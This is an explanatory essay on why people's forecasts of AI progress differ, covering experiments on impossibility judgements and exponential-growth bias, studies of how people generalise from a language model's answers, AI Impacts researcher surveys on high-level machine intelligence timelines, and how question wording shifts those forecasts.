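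Even toddlers can tell improbable events from impossible ones if they see them instead of hearing about them. *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) compared what 335 children aged 2 and 3 learned after watching nearly identical events of the two kinds. In the impossible version, a child got an object called a "blick" from a machine that appeared to have none inside. These children usually remembered the new word, and Feigenson told the American public radio station WBHM, in *Impossible, you say?*, that seeing the impossible event had given them a really big learning boost. Older children also seem to notice the difference. Pabla and colleagues report that children aged 5 to 9 take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones, so they don't treat improbable and impossible events alike even when they say that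 neither could happen.

Shtulman, who took no part in the toddler study, told the station that children do worse when they have no physical evidence of the event. Most people who answer surveys about future AI get only a one-sentence description, much like the children who heard about the peacock. Seeing a demonstration might change their answers, but it would also give them new information about what AI can do, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of its vividness from the effect of that information.

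### What adults think of first

Adults normally accept that strange events are possible, so we can't assume that forecasters make the children's mistake. But forecasters may at first consider fewer possibilities than they would after some thought. Pabla and colleagues cite experiments by Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman in which adults judged whether actions were possible. People normally agree that someone could do something immoral, such as stealing, but they denied it more often when they had to answer quickly. One explanation is that normal and acceptable actions come to mind by default, and that people need time to think of others.

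The ambiguity of "could" may account for part of this. In a study by Acierno and colleagues, adults asked to deliberate still called immoral actions impossible more than 25 per cent of the time. They probably didn't sincerely believe that nobody can steal. Pabla and colleagues suggest that these adults sometimes took the question to be about what is permissible. Similarly, someone who says that an AI system "can't" run a court may mean that it shouldn't. Asking for a probability under fixed resolution rules removes most of this ambiguity.

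Forecasts also allow more than two answers, unlike these experiments. A person who agrees that an event is possible may give it one chance in a million or one in two. The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to whether people rule a capability out altogether, which would correspond to a credence of zero. They can't explain why Ruth says 1 per cent and Omar says 20, since both already accept that the capability is possible.

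### Growth that doubles

Forecasts about AI often extend a trend, and people do this badly when a quantity grows by a constant factor. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that stood at 3 in 1971 and then rose to 7, 20, 55 and 148 by 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before. If this continues, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980. Someone who instead added the last increase, 93, each year would predict 613.

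In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition, and 90 per cent of them gave less than half the correct value. Timmers and Wagenaar describe the errors with a simple model. If a quantity multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as if the multiplier were αe^(βb), where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account and α raises or lowers their answers whatever the growth rate. Someone who extrapolates perfectly has α = 1 and β = 1. Most people who saw a series of numbers had a β of about 0.2, and α was typically 1 or slightly more.

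In the example, b is 1, so a person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by e^0.2, or about 1.22, instead of by 2.72. Starting from 148, this person expects the index to be about 403 in 1980, less than 2 per cent of the correct figure. When people saw a graph instead of numbers, β was only about 0.04, which gives 181. *Extrapolation of exponential time series* reports that giving people a longer series did not help.

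A more recent experiment used plain doubling. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, recruited 227 people from Swiss universities and excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The participants imagined a country with 974 infections and, without using a calculator, estimated the number after 30 days. For 111 of them, the number of infections doubled every three days. Thirty days is ten doublings, so the total grows by a factor of 1,024:

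| Day | Doublings so far | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 974 |
| 6 | 2 | 3,896 |
| 12 | 4 | 15,584 |
| 18 | 6 | 62,336 |
| 24 | 8 | 249,344 |
| 30 | 10 | 997,376 |

The median answer was 256,000, roughly the figure for day 24. The other participants read that infections grew by 26 per cent a day, which is practically the same growth. Their median answer was 15,000, roughly the figure for day 12. The median answer was therefore two doublings too low in the first group and six too low in the second. In the first group, 67 per cent of participants guessed too low, compared with 90 per cent in the second.

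The size of the bias depended on how fast the growth was and how it was described. When infections doubled only every eight days, the median answer was 15,000, slightly above the correct 13,105. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth as 9 per cent a day, the median fell to 5,000, again well short. Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it. At the end, more than four in five participants in each group said that most of the others had probably guessed too low on the faster series.

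Suppose some measure of AI performance doubled every six months for five years, growing 1,024-fold. A forecaster who expected two fewer doublings would predict 256-fold growth, and might think anyone who predicted the larger figure was being absurd. Yet the measure would reach the forecaster's predicted level after four years, only one year early. Two people can therefore seem to disagree much more when they forecast a quantity than when they forecast a date.

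Timmers and Wagenaar found that people extrapolate shrinking quantities much better than growing ones. A rise in population, for example, can be presented as a fall in land per person. They gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, who had 30 seconds for each problem. Among those who predicted the value for 1980, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting numbers. The best quarter extrapolated about correctly, while students at the lower quartile had a β of only 0.22 to 0.31. Other students named the year in which the series would reach a certain level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even students at the lower quartile said 1980 or 1982.

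These differences between people had not shown up with rising series because almost everyone failed badly. Timmers and Wagenaar compare this to testing people's strength by asking them to lift 1,000 kilograms. Education may account for some of the differences. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. People who knew more mathematics underestimated them less, and so did people who saw the data on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. AI researchers use such scales routinely, so they probably underestimate exponential growth less than Swiss law students do. These experiments don't show whether the bias makes the dates in expert surveys later, or by how many years.

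Outside the laboratory, a low answer may be correct, because many trends that begin exponentially level off, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers have suggested that people may expect growth to slow because it so often does. The experimenters ruled out a slowdown by stating that the growth would continue, but nobody can promise someone forecasting AI progress that money, electricity and training data will keep pace. When forecasters predict less than the trend implies, they may have misjudged the multiplication, or they may expect growth to slow. To find out which, we would have to ask them to continue the trend assuming nothing interrupts it.

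### From one AI answer to another

Some experiments have asked people what they expect of an AI system after seeing some of its work. With humans, one answer is often a good guide to what else the person can do. Someone who can do university physics can almost certainly do school arithmetic, because people find the physics harder and learn it later. Language models don't learn in that order, so human difficulty is a poorer guide to what a model will get wrong. According to the laboratory study *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people still project human difficulty onto models. They therefore find it implausible that a model could do a task that people find hard, and assume it can do one that people find easy.

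A person might rank three tasks as easy, medium and hard, and assume that any system that can do one of them can also do the easier ones. The system can then do none of the tasks, only the easy one, the easy and medium ones, or all three. If they give each of these four cases 25 per cent, they have 25 per cent credence that it can do the hard task. Seeing it succeed at the easy task rules out only the first case, so that credence rises to 33 per cent. If it fails at the easy task instead, the credence falls to zero. If they see it succeed at the hard task, they become certain that it can do the easy one.

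Each of these steps follows Bayes' rule, so the error is in the assumption about difficulty. The four cases don't include a system that fails at simple sums but proves hard theorems, so a person who reasons this way in effect gives such a system zero probability.

Real people are less rigid than this, but *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a similar asymmetry. Each participant, recruited online, estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The researchers didn't tell participants which model it was. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles.

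For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. For random pairs, the model predicted on average a 46 per cent chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. The model also learned something like a ranking of tasks by difficulty. If the AI got a basic question about colour right, people would probably not change their view of how it would do on advanced chemistry, but they were more likely to if it got the colour question wrong. Vafa and colleagues warn that such interpretations of individual examples don't hold in every case.

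People's generalisations from a model's correct answer were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match but failed an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, people who saw the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the next question right.

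A more capable model can make this problem worse. In a hypothetical example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do all arithmetic but nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model's advanced work will probably trust it with all of mathematics, and so may get more wrong answers from it than from the weaker model.

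Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing eight models with people's expectations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a user who would rely on a model only if 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. That difference is small, and the researchers took people's expectations from their trained predictor instead of asking people afresh about each model. All eight models date from 2023, so their particular failures are weak evidence about current systems.

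People can also rate AI too highly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants judged themselves, other people and AI agents, and tended to overestimate how well the AI did relative to themselves. They also expected the AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. In LEAP, however, members of the public gave a later date than experts for AI that can handle long software tasks, so overestimating AI's performance doesn't mean that the public expects fast progress.

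The belief that an AI system is about equally good at everything could lead people to underrate or overrate it. Suppose Ruth last saw a chatbot fail at a simple sum, while Omar last saw one solve an Olympiad problem. If both hold this belief, Ruth will rate AI too low on tasks it does well, and Omar will rate it too high on tasks it does badly. They would disagree about nearly every capability because they saw different examples, even if they had the same prior and reasoned in the same way.

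Such differences could depend on profession, because a translator and a programmer encounter AI in different tasks and find different things hard. Vafa and colleagues didn't test this, since they analysed all their participants together and left differences between people for later work. Each participant also saw only one answer at a time, whereas a specialist who has followed AI for years has seen thousands. The gap between 46 and 32 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how far the forecasts of engineers and economists would differ.

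People who know a job well can still misjudge where AI will help with it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* describes a study in which management consultants had access to GPT-4. On a task beyond the model's abilities, this access could make their work worse.

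## Surveys of AI researchers and differences among them

None of the experiments with language models compared different professions. Surveys of AI researchers give some evidence on the narrower question of whether background predicts what people say about future AI even when they all know the technology well. The surveys target people who have recently published AI research, and the organisers know where many respondents studied, how long they have worked in the field and how often others cite them.

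### The same question from 2016 to 2024

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its main question is about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider whether machines could do the tasks, not whether they are used for them, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

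*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2016 survey, which went to everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up that another team ran in 2019. That team reworded many questions and used a less demanding definition of HLMI, which required machines to outdo the typical paid worker at only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that the 2022 survey repeated the 2016 one with almost identical questions.

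AI Impacts widened its 2023 survey to six conferences and journals, and used the same six for its latest survey in December 2024. It published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main figures.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
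| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two | 524 | 20% | 2060 |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

Each date is based on answers from fewer people than the table suggests, because most respondents saw only some of the questions. The HLMI date came from 259 people in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. In the latest survey, the organisers found that they had invited some people by mistake, and removing them left 1,580.

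The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The addition of four new venues doesn't explain the shift, because in 2023 respondents from those venues and respondents from the two original conferences gave dates only about three months apart. Among people who named years directly, the average time to an even chance of HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (95 per cent confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

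Each survey mostly reached different people, so the table can't show how individuals changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and their combined date moved in the opposite direction, from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, and the change happened well before ChatGPT.

The date by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance changed much less than the headline date. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, had since moved later, even though researchers now expected machines to be able to do everything sooner.

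All of these forecasts are now fairly old. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said that AGI already exists, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, but 52 per cent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. A media poll of this size deserves little weight beside the larger surveys, and its definition of AGI is looser than that of HLMI. Still, it suggests that researchers may now disagree about whether AGI already exists as well as about when it will arrive.

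### How the choice of group moves the date

The AI Impacts surveys define an AI researcher as someone who publishes at certain venues. Other definitions are just as reasonable and can give other dates. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013, first published in 2016, that put the same questions to four groups. They used a weaker definition of HLMI than AI Impacts did: a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Here is when each group saw an even chance of it:

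| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2092 |
| Participants at two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2073 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2097 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2072 |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2081 |

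The median date across all respondents was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or later. Respondents from the AGI conferences gave the earliest dates and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Averaging the four group medians, so that each group counts equally, gives 2047, seven years later than the overall median from the same replies.

The most-cited authors gave a median date for HLMI ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts did, but their mean date was a year earlier. A few people in every group gave dates centuries away, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median. With 29 respondents among the most-cited authors, neither comparison is very secure evidence of which group was more sceptical. The groups differed more clearly over what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent from the AGI conferences gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would greatly surpass humans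 within 30 years of HLMI, while the median most-cited author gave 50 per cent.

Attendees of the AGI conferences may have given early dates because of what they learned there, or they may have attended because they already believed that AGI was coming. People who expect AGI to be centuries away seldom travel to a conference about it. We can't determine which explanation is right by comparing the groups. The same problem affects surveys of the whole field, because students who think AI will never amount to much have a good reason to study something else, and so won't be surveyed as AI researchers.

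### What predicts a researcher's answer

In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. The figures for the two countries with the most respondents were similarly far apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49 per cent shorter. In 2022 and 2023, Asian-educated respondents again expected HLMI significantly sooner than North Americans. Portfolio gives no figures by region for the 2024 survey.

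In 2023, Grace and colleagues found an 11-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and all others. The 2016 gap, between Asian and North American respondents, was 44 years, but everybody's timelines had shortened by 2023. The combined date was then 24 years away, and 39 per cent of the respondents whose region the researchers could compare had studied in Asia. If these respondents' timelines were on average 11 years shorter than the others', they expected HLMI in about 17 years and the others in about 28. Their timelines were therefore roughly 40 per cent shorter, compared with 59 per cent in 2016. The gap was still large in 2023, but these percentages don't show that it is closing, because the comparison groups differ.

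Differences within regional groups can be much larger than the 11-year gap between them. Suppose individual researchers' even-chance years have a standard deviation of 20 years, or a variance of 400. An 11-year gap between 39 per cent of the respondents and the other 61 per cent would contribute about 29 of that (0.39 × 0.61 × 11²), so region would account for only about 7 per cent of the variance.

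Other details about respondents predicted less. The 2018 paper reported that neither citations nor seniority predicted the HLMI date, and Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field in 2023. However, the 2023 comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. Each quarter of respondents contained 36 to 65 people, while the regional comparison had groups of 624 and 985. If answers were equally scattered in both cases, comparing the most-cited and least-cited quarters was nearly four times as noisy as comparing regions. A gap of 11 years between those quarters could easily have gone undetected. Respondents also tended to be junior, with a median of only five years in their area.

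The evidence about subfields is indirect because it groups researchers by where they publish instead of what they work on. Of the 38 forecasts that Grace and colleagues compared, 35 differed by less than seven months between authors from the two original conferences and the rest. The exceptions were the full automation of all occupations (a difference of about six years), beating professional testers at all Atari games (four and a half years) and telephone banking (just over one year). Many people (529) had published in both sets of venues, and all the venues cover AI in general, so the result does not show whether specialists in robotics and specialists in language models would agree.

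Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes from HLMI than men did, whether good or bad, but Grace and colleagues report no such difference in when respondents expected HLMI to arrive. Only around one in ten respondents were women, so this was again a weak test for a difference in timing. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 per cent in both industry and academia. Grace and colleagues don't give separate HLMI dates for these two groups.

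Much of the disagreement seems to be between people with similar backgrounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose text was drafted by language models and checked by researchers, states that people in the same organisations often have similar training and look at the same data, yet reach very different conclusions about timelines. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), only 10 per cent said "a lot".

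### People missing from the results

A survey of AI researchers can miss someone's opinion for three reasons. The person may never have entered the field, may have entered it but not been on the mailing list, or may have received the invitation and not responded. Most of the available checks concern this last group.

People who don't reply can shift the average a lot because there are so many of them. If 15 per cent of those invited reply, and the other 85 per cent would have given dates ten years later on average, then the average for everyone invited is 8.5 years later than the published figure. With a response rate of 10 per cent, it is nine years later. A low response rate doesn't bias the average if the people who reply think like those who don't, but it is impossible to tell from the replies alone whether they do.

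AI Impacts tried to keep people with strong views about AI risk from being overrepresented in its 2023 survey. The invitations said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so that such people would have less reason to take part than if they had seen the full list of questions. The organisers also offered $50, because payment had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. The invitations did not fully hide the survey's subject, since they linked to earlier surveys that the press had covered widely.

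Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely.

Reweighting can correct for differences like these by counting each Asian respondent for slightly more, until Asia's share of the results matches its share of the invitations. In this survey, 39 per cent of the respondents were educated in Asia. If they replied at 84 per cent of the usual rate, they would be about 46 per cent of those invited. Given the gap of 11 years, raising their share from 39 to 46 per cent would make the average date about 0.8 years earlier. (This treats people who live in Asia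 and people who studied there as the same, which is only roughly true.) The regional imbalance in replies therefore had little effect on the headline date, even though region is the strongest known predictor of the answer. The other imbalances matter only if the characteristic in question is also associated with earlier or later dates, which nobody has shown for citations.

The correction assumes that the Asian researchers who replied think like those who didn't. If people everywhere are more likely to reply when they find HLMI exciting, every region's average forecast will be too early, and reweighting the regions won't correct this. That would require knowing how excited the non-respondents were, which can't be learned from their web pages. The reweighting in LEAP has the same limit.

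Grace and colleagues have some evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate their survey. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain that it would come by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year only from 50 to about 46 per cent. This limits how much a small committed group could have raised the average, but the other 92 per cent could still have had a milder bias.

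Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave human extinction from AI a median probability of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. It isn't clear that this difference reflects bias. Thinking about the subject may have made people more worried, in which case their answers deserve extra weight. They may instead have thought about it because they were already worried, in which case their answers don't deserve extra weight.

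Weighting can't correct for people who were never on the list. The organisers of the 2024 survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies have been publishing less at the six venues. The heads of these companies expect human-level AI much sooner than most experts do. If their research staff do too, the 2042 date is later than the whole field would predict, and the gap grows as the companies publish less. If they don't, the date could be too early. To find out, someone would have to draw up a list of employees and invite them directly.

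### Explaining the gap between regions

The regional gap is the best evidence in these surveys that background matters, but "Asia" and "North America" refer only to where respondents took their first degree. Possible explanations include cultural differences, language problems, different readings of the question, and differences in who replied. The published results make some of these less likely but don't establish which is correct.

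Translation errors by the organisers are unlikely, because the survey was in English. Many people educated in Asia were reading a second language and so may have misunderstood it more often, but the same is true of most people educated in Europe. If language were the cause, Europeans should also give earlier dates than North Americans. The figure of 11 years can't be used to check this, because it combines the two groups. Incoherent answers are a direct sign of misunderstanding. In 2023, about 200 respondents gave probabilities that fell as the date moved further away, and the organisers excluded these answers. If such mistakes were no more common among people educated in Asia, the language explanation would be much less convincing.

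Asian-educated researchers' earlier forecasts probably don't result from taking HLMI to mean something less demanding than "every task". In 2016 they also gave earlier dates for each occupation in the survey, including truck driver and surgeon, and a loose reading of "every task" is unlikely to have affected those forecasts. The gap also appeared in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues used a different definition.

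People may also differ in how they use numbers. Someone who dislikes extreme answers might say 25 per cent where another person with the same opinion says 5, and so would seem to expect HLMI sooner. This could affect only the randomly chosen half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, not the half who named years. A regional gap of the same size in both halves would rule out this explanation, while a gap only among those who gave probabilities would strongly support it. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so this comparison needs no new survey.

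Respondents educated in Asia gave an "extremely good" outcome from HLMI a median probability of 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among North Americans. When the survey asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the Asian median was again higher, at 10 per cent compared with 5. These answers only partly fit the cultural explanation that people in Asia are more enthusiastic about technology, because general optimism about AI should have lowered the second figure. The pattern looks more like a belief that AI will be powerful, for good or ill, which would also be consistent with predicting early dates. The source of that belief can't be determined from these answers.

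The gap could also come from who replied. Response rates were somewhat lower in Asia, but that alone can't create a difference between regions. People with short timelines would have to be especially keen to reply if they had studied in Asia, but not if they had studied elsewhere, and this would have to hold in four surveys run by two teams with different payments and response rates. Chance is unlikely to produce this pattern four times, but a lasting difference in who finds such surveys interesting could. An organiser could test this by offering a much larger payment to a random subset of invitees. If the extra replies narrowed the gap, non-response would be part of the cause.

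Researchers may also enter the field for different reasons in different countries. Suppose that in one country the strongest students choose AI because it pays best, while in another they choose it only if it fascinates them. The researchers from the two countries would then hold different views even if the countries' populations didn't. Age and experience are less promising explanations, because they could account for the gap between regions only if they also predicted the date a researcher gives for HLMI, and no survey has shown that seniority does. Researchers in different regions may also disagree about what AI can do today, but respondents to these surveys weren't asked about that.

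Many of the Asian-educated respondents in 2016 were studying or working outside Asia, so their answers could help separate the effects of upbringing and workplace. If Chinese-educated researchers in American laboratories gave the same dates as their American-educated colleagues, and later dates than Chinese-educated researchers in China, then their current workplace, including its conversations and access to AI systems, would probably matter more than where they grew up. If they instead agreed with the researchers in China, the cause would more likely lie in their earlier lives. But the people who moved abroad were not a random sample of those who could have, and they may have left partly because of what they already believed about AI.

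## Question wording and the starting point respondents assume

The effect of wording is much easier to measure than the effect of background, because survey organisers can randomly assign versions of a question but can't randomly assign who grows up in China and who in North America. If they give each respondent one of two versions at random, the two groups in a large sample will contain about the same share of Asian-educated researchers, optimists and every other sort of person, including sorts that nobody thought to record. If the groups then give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the cause, since chance seldom produces a big gap between large random groups.

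A difference in answers between two versions of a question is a *framing effect* if the versions have the same substance. Randomly assigning respondents to the versions can show whether wording affects some groups more than others, if the organisers compare the versions within each group. If a new wording halves everyone's timelines, the more sceptical profession is still more sceptical. But if it affects only economists, a gap between economists and engineers could appear in one version of a survey and vanish in another. Random assignment can't establish that the versions have the same substance, or show which one gets more accurate answers.

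### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, half of the respondents named the years by which they expected given chances of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their combined forecast put an even chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their combined forecast put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 11-year gap between researchers educated in Asia and everyone else. Question format doesn't account for the change since the 2022 survey, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the two formats together gave then.

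The 2019 survey showed the same pattern. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that timelines were 57 per cent shorter when respondents named years than when they gave probabilities. By that figure, a researcher whose probabilities implied an even chance in 40 years would have named a year about 17 years away.

Their analysis also weakens one piece of evidence about background. Zhang and colleagues got their 2019 figure of 49 per cent shorter timelines for Asian-educated researchers from a model that used only respondents' backgrounds. When they added features of the survey to the model, only the format of the question was a significant predictor. The format could account for the regional gap only if Asian-educated respondents had happened to receive the "name a year" version more often. More simply, the estimate for region may have been noisy, because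 the forecasts came from fewer than 300 people. However, surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 also found a regional gap.

Nobody has shown why the two formats give different dates. One possible reason is that asking for the year by which HLMI is 90 per cent likely presupposes that there is such a year. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive has to name one anyway or skip the question. In the other format, this person can write a low probability for every date.

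The method of analysis may also contribute. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance within 10 years, 20 per cent within 20 years and 40 per cent within 50 years. The respondent hasn't said when the chance would be even, so the researchers estimate that date by fitting a curve to the three points. Zhang and colleagues point out that curves of this type always approach 100 per cent, even if the respondent thinks HLMI may never happen. The curve will therefore give an even-chance date more than 50 years away, which the respondent might reject.

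Respondents may also treat the numbers in the question as hints. A person with no firm opinion might assume that the organisers chose the fixed dates because the answer lies somewhere among them.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, which produces their headline date of 2047. Using only the answers of people who named years would have given 2040, and using only the other half's answers would have given 2057.

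### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents to the same survey forecast *full automation of labour* (FAOL) instead of HLMI. FAOL is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As in the HLMI question, respondents were told to forecast feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

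This gap of 69 years is surprising because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon or truck driver does, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or shortly afterwards. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. The 2022 gap was 104 years, from 2060 to 2164.

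Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, and offer several possibilities. If both questions are about the same event, the gap is a very large framing effect. But people can reasonably doubt that an occupation is only a list of tasks. A head teacher, for example, also has to decide which tasks matter on a given day and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Someone could imagine machines that beat people at each separate task and still couldn't run a school. Deciding what matters is arguably a task too, which "every task" would include, but respondents may not have thought of it while filling in a form.

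The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who forecast FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Suppose researchers think HLMI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2116 if nothing disrupts science. For disruption alone to lower that to 50 per cent, they would have to give a 37.5 per cent chance to a disruption that stops AI progress for good, or a higher chance to one that only delays it.

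Disruption explains the early part of the forecasts less well. The forecast chance of HLMI reaches 10 per cent in 2027, and that of FAOL in 2037. If a 37.5 per cent risk of permanent disruption applied from the start, the chance of FAOL would reach 10 per cent when the chance of HLMI reached 16 per cent. The chance of HLMI rises from 10 to 50 per cent over twenty years, or about two points a year, so the gap would be roughly three years instead of ten. Fear of disruption may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

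Respondents had also answered different questions before they reached the main one. Those who forecast FAOL had just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a particular difficult job could make full automation seem further away. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). AI researchers work in computing and mathematics themselves, and may have chosen jobs like their own because they know how hard these are, or because familiar jobs came to mind first. If familiarity was the reason, surgeons or electricians would name different occupations, and might also give different dates.

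Respondents may not have read the questions as the organisers intended. "Occupation" may bring to mind a plumber working under a sink, while "task" may suggest something done at a computer. Despite the instructions, some may also have forecast when employers would actually replace everyone.

A future survey could separate some of these explanations by asking the FAOL question in four versions: with the opening occupations, with the assumption about disruption, with both, and with neither. If the gap remained in all four, the difference between "task" and "occupation" would be the most likely cause.

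Until somebody does this, it is unclear how to summarise the two dates. Most reports give only the earlier one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, which would put the date for an even chance somewhere between 2047 and 2116. This makes sense if the questions are two imperfect ways of asking about the same event, but if they are about different events, the combined date does not forecast either one.

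### Percentages and odds

The format of an answer has a much greater effect when probabilities are very small. From June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity in the same tournament that produced the Mathematical Olympiad forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) explains. The institute also asked 912 college graduates from the general public to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5 per cent.

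In a follow-up, the institute put the question differently to people from the same sample. They saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the number X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. Here are the medians for extinction from any cause and from AI:

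| Risk by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as 1 in X | Ratio between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

On the scale of odds from the earlier example of Ruth and Omar, someone would need between eight and nine test results, each five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, to move from 1 in 15 million to 5 per cent. These people's estimates fell by the same amount on that scale because the form had changed.

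People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Few would think to write 0.0000067 per cent, which is roughly a chance of 1 in 15 million. Those who think extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1, 2 or 5 per cent because these look like small numbers. In the other format, respondents express a small chance as one in a large number, and the examples help them choose that number. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president will give a number above 10 million.

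The examples may have misled people as well as helping them. Most people have no settled figure for the risk of extinction, and a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million might lead them to think the answer should be that small. We can't tell how much of the change came from the examples and how much from the odds format, because the institute introduced both at once. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving some people percentages with the same rare examples, and others odds with only common ones, such as a die landing on five.

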